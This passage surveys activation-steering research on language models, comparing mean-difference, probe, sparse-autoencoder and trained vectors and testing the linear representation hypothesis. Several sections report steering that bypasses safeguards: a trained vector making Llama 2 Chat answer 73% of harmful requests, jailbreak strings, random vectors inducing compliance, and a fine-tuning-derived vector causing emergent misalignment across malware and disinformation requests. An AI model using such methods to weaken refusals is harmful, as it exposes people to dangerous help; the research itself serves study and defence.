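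Subtraction is the most common method in the table, but the last column doesn't show that it is the best, because each row measures something different. Few of these experiments tried a second method on the same data, and their results differ on which method is better. For sentiment, a trained direction flipped three times as many reviews as the mean difference did. For chess, a probe's weights worked almost as well as the mean difference, and for truth, which of those two worked better depended on the model.

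### What each method needs and optimises

| Method | What it needs | What it optimises |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | Two groups of inputs, or contrast pairs | Nothing, since it is only a subtraction |
| Probe weights | The same labelled inputs | Accuracy in reading the label |
| Trained vector | Examples of the wanted output, and gradients through the model | Probability of the wanted output |
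| Sparse autoencoder | A very large amount of unlabelled text, then a label for each direction | Rebuilding activations from few directions |

Only the trained vector is optimised to change the model's output in the intended way. The other methods find a direction by a different criterion, so it may or may not steer well.

A probe's weights can point in a different direction from the mean difference. White counted open mouths in 75% of smiling faces and 23% of unsmiling ones. Suppose a toy network's first number is 1 for a smile and its second is 1 for an open mouth, and both are otherwise 0. The smiling faces then average (1, 0.75) and the unsmiling ones (0, 0.23), so the mean difference is (1, 0.52). Adding it to a face makes the face smile and opens its mouth about halfway. A probe with the weights (1, 0) classifies every face correctly without using the mouth.

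With noisy activations the probe may do the opposite. Linear discriminant analysis, a standard way of fitting a probe, uses the weights

w = Σ⁻¹v

where v is the mean difference and Σ records how much the numbers vary within each group, separately and together. In this example they vary independently, so the formula divides each entry of v by that number's variance, which is about 0.18 for the mouth. If the smile number has a variance of 0.01, w is about (100, 2.9), which is nearly pure smile. If its variance is 0.36, w is about (2.8, 2.9), and the probe relies on the mouth as much as on the smile. That is twice the mouth's share in the mean difference.

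When the numbers vary together, the formula can also give weight to a number whose average is the same in both groups. This happened in the earlier example with true and false statements, where the mean difference was (2, 0) and the probe's weights were proportional to (1, −1).

Balancing the groups, as White did, removes a confound from a mean difference. A probe's weights also depend on how noisy each property is, which is harder to predict. The mean difference is simpler, and it can also work better for reading a property. Mallen and Belrose (2023) compared probing methods on models that make mistakes when "Bob" is in the prompt, and found that a mean-difference classifier generalised best.

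### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

With a sparse autoencoder, nobody has to choose a property in advance. Its encoder turns an activation h into a list of values z that is much longer than h but mostly zeros. Each value belongs to a feature, which has its own direction, and the decoder rebuilds h by adding up these directions, each multiplied by its value. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the training loss as

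loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ × (number of non-zero values in z)

where ĥ is the rebuilt activation and λ is the price of using one more feature. Nothing in the loss refers to concepts or behaviour. The hope is that the cheapest way to describe many activations with few directions is to give each recurring concept a direction of its own.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a chat model, the largest with 34 million features. They worked out what a feature stood for by looking at the inputs that activated it most. One feature was most active on passages about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on photographs of the bridge, although they had trained the autoencoder only on text.

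They steered by clamping the feature, which means holding its value z at a chosen number c. If d is the feature's direction, this works out as

h' = h + (c − z)d

Clamping a feature is steering with a coefficient that changes from token to token so that the feature always ends at the same value. OpenAI clamped the sentiment neuron in 2017.

Templeton and colleagues set c to ten times the highest value the feature had reached on ordinary text. When they asked the model about its physical form, it said it was the Golden Gate Bridge instead of giving its usual answer that it was an AI without a body. In May 2024 Anthropic let the public talk to a steered version, Golden Gate Claude, for a day. It suggested spending ten dollars on the toll to drive across the bridge, and it wrote love stories about a car that longed to cross.

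At this strength the model still wrote fluent sentences, but they were about the bridge instead of whatever the user had asked about. *Evaluating Feature Steering* (2024), a later Anthropic study of 29 other features in the same model, looked for a safe range of steering strengths. Steering factors between −5 and 5 did little harm to scores on knowledge tests, while stronger steering lowered them and could make the model unusable.

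### AxBench

The Golden Gate Bridge feature is one striking example among 34 million features, so it doesn't show how often a feature's label predicts what the feature does. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on a large scale, using two layers in each of two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each layer, it took 500 concepts, such as "terms related to apple trees", from the automatic labels of existing sparse-autoencoder features. This should have favoured the autoencoders, since each concept already had a feature. The other methods learned each concept from 144 examples, half of which contained it.

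To score steering, they had the model follow ten ordinary instructions for each concept while a method pushed it towards the concept. A language model judged every answer from 0 to 2 on three questions: whether it contained the concept, whether it followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

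An answer rated 1, 2 and 2 scores 1.5 overall. If any of the three ratings is 0, the overall score is 0, so a perfect poem that leaves out apple trees scores 0, as does a list of apple trees in place of a poem. Wu, Arora and colleagues chose the steering strength for each concept on five of the instructions and reported the score on the other five.

For detection, they measured each method's AUROC on new texts with and without the concept (guessing scores 0.5). These are averages over the four layers:

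| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning) | 0.74 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 (one trained vector) | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| Mean difference | 0.24 | 0.94 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| Linear probe | 0.10 | 0.94 |

LoReFT trains a small, input-dependent change to the activations. It matched prompting on the smaller model, but on the larger one prompting did much better, scoring about 1.07 against LoReFT's 0.77. Larger models follow instructions better, which helps prompting but not a vector.

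The linear probe detected concepts as well as any method but steered worst of those in the table. The mean difference steered more than twice as well as the probe but still poorly, which is surprising after its success in the eight cases. The data may partly explain this poor result. According to *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), the examples with a concept answered different instructions from the examples without it. They were not contrast pairs, and with 72 texts in each group, the differences in subject matter may not have cancelled out.

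Bad labels explain part of the autoencoders' result. When *AxBench* used labelled examples to choose the best feature for each concept, detection rose to about 0.92, but steering didn't improve. A feature that responds to a concept may therefore do little to produce it.

### Training a vector on the model's outputs

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, had already argued that activations at an answer letter poorly predict what a model will write. They asked Llama 2 Chat whether to keep some buried gold or tell the authorities. The model recommended honesty even though they had appended the letter for keeping the gold to the question and added a mean-difference vector for seeking wealth. Panickssery and colleagues had relied on Llama 2 justifying whichever letter it was given, but Cao and colleagues found that it often doesn't, especially when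 the letter stands for something unethical.

Their method therefore uses whole answers, one that shows the wanted behaviour and one that shows the opposite. It leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts v to raise

s = log[p(wanted | v) / p(wanted)] − log[p(opposite | v) / p(opposite)]

Here p(wanted | v) is the probability of the wanted answer while v is added, and p(wanted) is its probability without steering. If the vector doubles the probability of the wanted answer and halves the probability of the opposite answer, s is log 4, or about 1.4. The method subtracts v and rewards the opposite answer in a random half of the training steps, so that the vector also works with a negative coefficient.

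On Llama 2 Chat, the largest differences were in requests for harmful help. The model answered none of them without steering or with a mean-difference vector, but it answered 73% with the trained vector. When the requests included strings of characters that act as jailbreaks, the unsteered model answered 16%. Subtracting the trained vector reduced this to 0%, while subtracting the mean-difference vector left it at 16%. The trained vectors for four character traits hardly changed the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, which stayed between 0.454 and 0.460, compared with 0.459 without steering.

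But the method did badly on *AxBench* concepts. Wu and colleagues compared it with two other ways of training a single vector. One raises the probability of example answers that contain the concept, and the other is their own method, Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS).

| Method | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.30 | 0.32 | not tested |
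| Cao and colleagues' method | 0.20 | 0.22 | not tested |
| Imitating example answers | 0.66 | 0.79 | 1.23 |
| RePS | 0.76 | 0.89 | 1.27 |
| Prompting | 0.70 | 1.08 | 1.55 |

Wu and colleagues think Cao's formula fails here because it measures everything against the unsteered model, which keeps the vector close to that model's usual behavior. The unsteered model is very unlikely to mention the Golden Gate Bridge in a programming answer, for example. RePS drops the comparison and gives the wanted answer extra weight when the unsteered model is unlikely to produce it. For negative steering, RePS removes the part of the activation that points along the vector instead of subtracting a fixed amount.

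On Gemma-2-2B, RePS did slightly better than prompting at layer 10 but worse at layer 20 (0.61 against 0.73). At layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter model, it closed about three quarters of the gap between the mean difference and prompting. Most of that improvement came from training on outputs at all, since plain imitation had already closed over 60% of the gap. At that model's layer 31, RePS scored 0.62, against 1.07 for prompting.

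Vectors did beat prompting in one test, in which Wu and colleagues gave models a rule and then had the user tell them to ignore it. On Gemma-3-27B, rules in the prompt scored at most 0.28, while a RePS vector, which no instruction in the prompt can switch off, scored 0.73. Larger models were more likely to drop the rule because they follow instructions better.

Training a vector guarantees that it has an effect on the training examples, but not that it stands for one thing. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a model for four unrelated tasks, each at a different strength.

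### Objections to the scoring

Jørgensen and Hansen object that prompting is an unfair comparison, because developers train chat models to follow prompts. That is true, but it doesn't matter to someone who only wants text about apple trees. They also found that the language model used as a judge had given some answers 0 for the concept even though they were exactly on topic. In a small trial, Danish students rated some answers more generously than the judge did, but there was no clear bias for or against any method.

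They mainly criticize the automatic labels. They relabeled the features by finding which tags on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, best matched the posts where each feature was active. With the new labels, steering with features in Gemma-2-9B worked about as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that had scored about 0.6 in *AxBench*. Prompting still scored higher. Its score also rose with the new labels, perhaps because tags such as "baseball" are easier to understand than the automatic labels.

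This supports the use of some features for steering, but Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags for each site and layer. AxBench instead started with a concept and used each method to find a direction for it, as a developer who needs to steer against flattery would. Jørgensen and Hansen also write that AxBench used one strength for all features, but it chose a strength for each concept, so a single strength can't explain the improvement. They describe feature steering as "controlled damage" and recommend it for research more than for products.

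### Directions from words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which finds directions without contrast pairs, labels or a trained dictionary. For each layer, the method measures how a small shift in the activation changes the model's final activations, at the same token and at later ones, and averages this over 1,000 ordinary texts. Combining the average with the model's output step gives one vector for every token in the vocabulary.

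Suppose the later layers compute the score for "lightning" by adding half of an activation's second number to its first. Raising the first number by 1 raises the score by 1, and raising the second by 1 raises it by 0.5, so the vector for "lightning" is (1, 0.5). In a real model these effects differ from text to text, and averaging them keeps the part common to all the texts.

In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to think of a sport and then name it. Replacing the activation's component along the "soccer" direction with one along the "rugby" direction made the model name rugby. Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

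They repeated this with ordinary concept vectors, made by subtracting the average over 100 other concepts. They split each vector into two parts. The first, which could be built from a few word vectors, held only 6% to 7% of the variance, and the second held the rest. After they rescaled both parts to the same size, the first succeeded in 59% of trials and the second in 5%. The test favours the first part, because the model has to name a word and word vectors are designed to promote words. Even so, most of a mean-difference vector can evidently be irrelevant to the intended effect.

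The lens has vectors only for single tokens, and many traits can't be named in one token. In *Extracting Steering Vectors from the J Space*, Makwana (2026) built steering vectors for Qwen3-1.7B from a few related words. These worked very well for simple behaviours such as writing in capitals, but were brittle and prone to causing hallucinations for complex behaviours that a few words can't capture.

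A full description might give a better direction than a few words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to turn the description back into an activation. The second copy could in principle supply a vector for any sentence, but unlike the lens, it needs a long training run of its own.

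### Single neurons again

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders partly because a single neuron often fires on several unrelated inputs. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) instead examines what a neuron adds to the residual stream, which is always a multiple of the neuron's column in the layer's output weights. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and it adds "John" in both cases. In the paper's samples, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer.

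If a neuron's column stands for one thing, it can serve as a ready-made steering vector. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Shone and Dunlap used either a simple similarity search or an AI agent to choose neurons, based on the texts that activated them, automatic descriptions of them and the words that the Jacobian lens gave for their columns. The chosen columns steered open models about as well as trained methods did. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

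How impressive the steering result is depends on which method it is compared with. In *AxBench*, methods that learned from labelled examples scored from 0.10 for a probe to 0.74 for LoReFT. Someone also still has to find the right neuron among the hundreds of thousands in a model.

Other evidence also favours neurons. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) finds that neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly. The *Neuron Persona Library*, a public website, records how Qwen3-8B answered when asked who it was, as each of its 442,368 neurons was pushed up and then down in turn. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or about 4%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI, such as a smallpox virus when one neuron in layer 7 was pushed up.

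These pushes were large, between 0.5 and 1.25 times the typical length of the activation. All the replies answer a single question, and another language model sorted them into categories. When 580 clear cases were rerun with the prompts batched differently, 536 came out the same. Testing random vectors of the same length would show how many of these characters depend on the neuron and how many on the size of the push.

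## How far a direction stands for one thing

A change in the model's average answer is weak evidence that a steering vector stands for the property it is named after, whichever method produced the vector. The average can move in the intended direction even when the answers to some inputs move the opposite way, and adding the vector may also change things that nobody measured.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

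Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, looked at single inputs instead of averages. They made vectors by Contrastive Activation Addition, the method that Panickssery and colleagues used on Llama 2, for 40 sets of two-choice questions. The models were Llama 2 Chat with 7 billion parameters and Qwen 1.5 Chat with 14 billion. For each question they measured

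m = score(answer that shows the behaviour) − score(other answer)

at seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a straight line. They call the slope of this line steerability. A negative slope means that adding the vector makes the behaviour less likely on that question.

Every behaviour had some questions with negative slopes, and for several behaviours almost half the questions did. If 60% of questions have a slope of 1 and 40% have a slope of −0.5, the average is still 0.4, and someone who sees only the average will conclude that the vector works. Corrigibility was one of the better behaviours, with slopes clustered around a high value. The slopes for questions about immediate rewards formed two clusters, which may partly explain why adding the vector for that behaviour had no effect on Panickssery and colleagues' average on two-choice questions.

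Some of the variation came from the answer labels, although the researchers had balanced them so that the answer showing the behaviour was A as often as B, and "Yes" as often as "No". The corrigibility vector worked better when the corrigible answer was B, while the vector for a model's awareness of being a language model worked better when the matching answer was A. Balancing removes the letter from the vector, but later layers can still respond to the vector differently when the letters change. A vector that stood only for corrigibility should work equally well with either letter. For many behaviours, most of the variation had no known cause.

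Some behaviours barely responded to steering. Tan and colleagues suggest that the data may have been poor, that the model may have no direction for the behaviour, or that one name may cover several behaviours. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) give an example of the last in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*. They applied the same vectors at the same strength while four open models either filled in questionnaires about risk or performed tasks that involved taking risks. The directions that changed the questionnaire answers were largely separate from those that changed behaviour in the tasks. A "risk-taking" vector that changes a model's questionnaire answers may therefore have little effect on what the model does.

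### Changed prompts and changed models

Tan and colleagues tested the vectors on new inputs by adding instructions that told the model to show more or less of the behaviour. Vectors that worked on ordinary prompts usually still worked, though somewhat less well. The rank correlation between steerability with and without the instructions was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Vectors transferred better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This second correlation was weak, but it is a drawback because people mostly want steering for behaviour that the model doesn't already show.

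These tests bear on the linear representation hypothesis more than the original successes do. Almost any smooth function looks like a straight line under enough magnification. For a small coefficient,

m(h + αv) ≈ m(h) + α × v·∇m(h)

where ∇m(h) is the direction in which m rises fastest from the activation h. So a small push has a proportional effect in practically any network, including one with no concept directions. The hypothesis adds that the same v should work from every h, and the questions with negative slopes are places where it doesn't. A vector that still works after the prompt changes is better evidence for a real direction than a smooth response on the inputs that produced it.

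The same behaviours tended to be steerable in both models (a correlation of 0.77), so Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability depends mostly on the dataset. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three methods, including function vectors, on 36 models in 14 families. The results varied widely, and some models gained nothing or got worse. The two studies used different methods, so they don't strictly conflict. But Tan and colleagues tested only two models, and most of the eight cases rest on evidence from one or two.

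### Predicting which vectors will work

In tests on 36 of these question sets with Llama 2 Chat 7B, Braun found that one predictor of unreliable steering is disagreement among the training pairs, meaning that their differences point in different directions. Suppose two pairs give the differences (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), and two pairs for another behaviour give (1, 2) and (1, −2). Both averages are (1, 0), so the steering vectors are identical. But the first two differences each have a cosine of 0.995 with the average, while the second two each have a cosine of only 0.45, which shows that they agree less.

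The other sign is how much the activations with and without the behaviour overlap along the vector. Steering was more reliable when the two groups lay further apart, relative to the spread within each. Both checks need only the training data, so a developer can run them before steering.

Braun takes the failures to mean that a straight line is a poor approximation to how the model represents those behaviours. The results fit that explanation, but pairs would also disagree if the dataset mixed several behaviours, even if each had a good direction of its own. Gao (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering*, proposes a more specific shape, in which a concept has a central axis and a plane at right angles to it. Under this hypothesis, whether steering succeeds depends on which sector of the plane the activation is in, so the same vector can work on one input and fail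 on another.

Braun also made vectors for the same behaviours from seven kinds of prompt. The vectors pointed in noticeably different directions but steered about equally well. Similarly, in a toy network whose later layers respond only to the first number in a vector, adding (1, 0), (1, 1) or (1, −1) has the same effect. A vector that steers successfully may therefore be only one of many with enough of the component that affects the behaviour.

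Shukla, in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, used a sparse autoencoder to look for the component of a steering vector that encodes its concept. If the vector encodes the concept, that concept's feature should rank near the top when the autoencoder breaks the vector down. Across 950 concepts, four steering methods and five layers of Gemma-2-2B, the matching feature was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, no more often than chance. But the test could also fail because the feature's label is wrong. *AxBench*, which supplied many of the concepts, had already found that many of those features detect their labelled concepts poorly.

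### What steering costs

A vector that stands for one thing should not affect unrelated abilities. Turner and colleagues' wedding vector met this standard, but Panickssery and colleagues' hallucination vector affected other abilities too. Longer answers may suffer more than multiple-choice scores suggest. Stickland and colleagues found that steering lowered the quality of answers to complex questions, in some cases by as much as halving the pretraining compute would. Von Rütte and colleagues found that steered models became worse at predicting high-quality conversations.

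A steered model may lose ability for at least two reasons. The vector may contain a second property that matters for the task, or the push may be large enough to move the activations to values the later layers can't handle. Comparing the vector with random vectors of the same length helps to distinguish these causes. If the random vectors do as much damage, the loss is weak evidence about what the original vector represents.

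### Misalignment from a coding vector

Some side effects are worse than a lower score. Fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, showed that a steering vector can do this too. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code, then ran the original and the fine-tuned model on the same 6,000 requests for code:

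v = mean[h(fine-tuned model) − h(original model)]

They added this vector, multiplied by 3, to the original model while it read a prompt and wrote the first tokens of its answer. The prompts came from two collections of harmful requests that cover 16 categories, such as malware and disinformation. A language model judged whether each answer was both harmful and coherent.

The unsteered model almost never gave harmful answers. The steered model gave them in all 16 categories, and its overall rate was higher than the fine-tuned model's, though its rate was higher in only about half of the categories. Its answers also contained less stray code. Vectors from fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports also raised the rate of harmful answers. As the coefficient grew, harmful answers became more common, then rarer because the text became incoherent.

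The subtraction that produces v captures everything fine-tuning changed, and fine-tuning had already made the model broadly misaligned. The wider misalignment is therefore part of v, not a side effect of a direction for insecure code. It is a confound, like gender in the smile vector.

The vector might also work mainly by weakening refusal, since every test prompt was a harmful request. Korznikov and colleagues found in 2025 that even random vectors can make models comply with such requests. Dunefsky and Cohan's results are harder to explain that way, because their vectors for vulnerable code also drew harmful answers to open-ended questions about other topics.

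### Owls and acacia trees

A steering vector for one behaviour can also bring out another, even when the directions for the two don't overlap. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on documents about three fictitious characters, each with two unrelated habits. One character, Acaciawl, loves owls and acacia trees. This training alone changed neither behaviour. They then computed a mean-difference vector for one habit, added it, and checked whether the other habit appeared.

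| Character | Steered behaviour | Other behaviour | Rate of the other behaviour | Rate after removing the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acaciawl | Preferring owls | Preferring acacia trees | 60% | 70% |
| Quanquer | Interest in quantum mechanics | Wanting to conquer humanity | 90% | 80% |
| Ducky | Explaining science like a rubber duck | Discouraging friendships | 70% | 60% |

For the last column, Hahm and colleagues also computed a vector for the second habit and removed the first vector's component along it. The remaining vector was at right angles to the second habit's vector but still brought out that habit. Steering the same model without the documents had no such effect. The rates shown are the highest across many layers and strengths. They appear to be based on ten questions per behaviour, so the small differences between the last two columns are not meaningful.

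Similarly, Shen and colleagues' age direction also added eyeglasses. A plausible explanation for the characters is that the model has learned that whoever loves owls also loves acacias, so once steering makes it write like an owl lover, the later layers can supply the love of acacias. If so, the vector may still stand for owls. The side effect would come from what the model associates with owls, and subtraction at one layer would not reveal or remove it.

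### Days of the week on a circle

All this assumes that each property has a single direction, even if researchers find it imperfectly. Some properties need more than one. Bürger and colleagues added a second direction to account for truth in negated statements. Researchers reported in 2024 that refusal lies along a single direction, but later work found that it involves several.

The clearest case is the calendar. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched for groups of sparse-autoencoder directions that point in similar ways. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they found groups in which the days of the week lie in order around a circle, and others that do the same for months. With Monday as day 0, the position of day d is

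circle(d) = (cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7))

A feature that takes two numbers to describe may really be two separate features. Latitude and longitude, for example, count as two because they vary more or less independently. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. Real data meets this definition only to some degree.

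Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circle by giving them problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B solved 29 of 49 weekday problems and 143 of 144 month problems. The researchers then replaced the point on the circle with the point for another day and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. When they varied both the angle and the distance from the centre in Mistral, its answers changed with the angle. GPT-2 has the circles too but solved only 8 of the weekday problems, so finding a circle doesn't show that a model can calculate with it.

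Because the days of the week lie on a circle, moving from each day to the next takes a rotation, and the usual way of making a steering vector fails. The differences between each day and the next average to zero, because the seven steps lead back to the start. Using a single step doesn't work either. The step from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78), but adding it to Thursday, at (−0.90, 0.43), gives (−1.28, 1.21), which is still closest to Thursday and has turned slightly back towards Wednesday.

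A "Monday" vector, however, would work well. Adding 3 × (1, 0) to Thursday gives (2.10, 0.43), which is close to Monday's angle, and adding the same vector works from every other day. Someone who tested only that vector would find a reliable direction for Monday and would not suspect that the days lie on a circle.

Engels and colleagues point out that the circle is still linear in one sense, because it lies in a flat plane and each coordinate can be computed as a weighted sum. In their version of the hypothesis, features still add together, but each can have several dimensions. They found few other multidimensional features they could interpret, and don't know whether such features are rare or just hard to recognise.

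Csordás and colleagues (2024) found a code that departs further from the hypothesis. They trained recurrent networks, which like the LSTM keep one running summary, to repeat a sequence of tokens. Some of these networks stored different positions at different scales in the same space, like the layers of an onion, instead of giving each position its own direction. The size of a vector therefore encoded an item's position rather than how strongly the item was present. These were small networks trained on an artificial task, so the result shows that networks can learn such a code but provides little evidence about large language models.

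### One direction, four tasks

Hewitt wanted counterexamples in ordinary language models, with ordinary steering. The two experiments in the November 2026 note test the hypothesis's two claims, that a stronger concept means a longer vector and that concepts combine by addition.

In the first experiment, Hewitt trained one vector v together with four coefficients. Adding α₁v makes the model perform only the first of four tasks, adding α₂v makes it perform only the second, and so on. In the second experiment, v₁ steers for one task and v₂ for another, but v₁ + v₂ steers for a third task unrelated to either.

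Hewitt found the vectors by gradient descent. The training examples pair a request with a chosen answer that performs the task, and the objective is a likelihood with a penalty. Its general form for task i is

log p(chosen answer | request, αᵢv) − β × KL

where KL measures how far the steered model's predictions have moved from the original's and β sets the price of moving them. The penalty discourages vectors that get the answer right but wreck everything else. One task was negative sentiment. The model receives a neutral request, such as one for a few sentences about a weekly visit to the corner shop, and a language model judges whether the answer is negative. Hewitt chose negative over positive sentiment because ordinary answers are already somewhat positive.

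A few artificial neurons are enough to show how this is possible. Many networks use neurons that output max(0, s), where s is a weighted sum. Let x be the distance along v. The combination

max(0, x − 1) − 2 × max(0, x − 2) + max(0, x − 3)

is 0 up to x = 1, rises to 1 at x = 2, and is 0 again from x = 3. It responds to one range of strengths and ignores both weaker and stronger pushes. A second combination could respond between 4 and 6 and drive a different task.

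Addition can fail just as easily. Let v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0, 1), and suppose that three neurons each drive one task:

| Added vector | max(0, x − y) | max(0, y − x) | max(0, x + y − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| v₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| v₁ + v₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each vector alone activates its own neuron, and together they activate only the third.

A vector that produces a behaviour at one strength doesn't necessarily stand for that behaviour, and half the strength won't necessarily produce half as much of it. Two vectors that work separately may also fail when combined. Todd and colleagues' arithmetic with function vectors worked for some tasks and almost completely failed for others.

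### Are trained vectors unnatural?

One objection is that Hewitt deliberately built these vectors as counterexamples. An activation in a large model has thousands of numbers, and four tasks constrain them only slightly, so it may not be surprising that gradient descent finds a vector that satisfies all four. On this view, the hypothesis covers only directions that the network itself uses, such as those found with mean differences or sparse autoencoders, and not every vector an optimiser can find.

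Hewitt anticipates this objection and disagrees. Trained vectors steer better than mean differences and do less damage to the text, so it's unclear why mean differences should count as the natural ones. The average of many activations in a high-dimensional space is also an odd object. Hewitt allows that a precise definition of "natural" may exclude the counterexamples, and invites anyone who thinks the distinction matters to give one and show that it does.

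The first of these arguments is weaker than the second. Steering well shows control over the model's output, while the hypothesis concerns what the network represents when it reads ordinary text. The point about averages is a good one. The average of the seven weekdays is the centre of the circle, where none of them lies. White similarly found in 2016 that the midpoints between random codes produced poor faces.

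Africa (2026) offers retrospective intuitions for why mean differences should work, and defends them partly because they are natural. Arithmetic gives this some support. Adding a mean difference with a coefficient of 1 moves the average of one group exactly onto the average of the other, so if both groups are compact, the result should resemble activations that the model produces by itself. Hewitt sees some merit in Africa's intuition, but replies that mean differences still don't work particularly well compared with trained vectors, and that steering with them doesn't necessarily produce natural activations.

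One possible reply to Hewitt's challenge is to count a push as natural only if ordinary text moves activations along the same direction and about as far. It is not known whether the four-task vector fails this test, but many prominent steering results certainly would. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature and Turner and colleagues' anger vector produced their best-known effects at strengths far above normal. Anyone who dismisses Hewitt's vectors for leaving the normal range would also have to dismiss these results as evidence.

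A direction can also do several things without being trained by gradient descent. In the network that played Heist, the vector (1, 1, …, 1) sent the agent to different keys depending on its strength, though it wasn't built for that purpose.

The more modest claim that some directions behave linearly over some range still stands. Hewitt accepts it as an interesting approximation. The experiments don't rule out directions that are linear throughout, but they are a reason to test for linearity before assuming it. Researchers can measure the range by varying the coefficient, as Xu and colleagues did. Finding one coefficient that works doesn't show where the range ends, or whether there is one. Within such a range, on inputs like those tested, it is reasonable to treat a direction as standing for its property.
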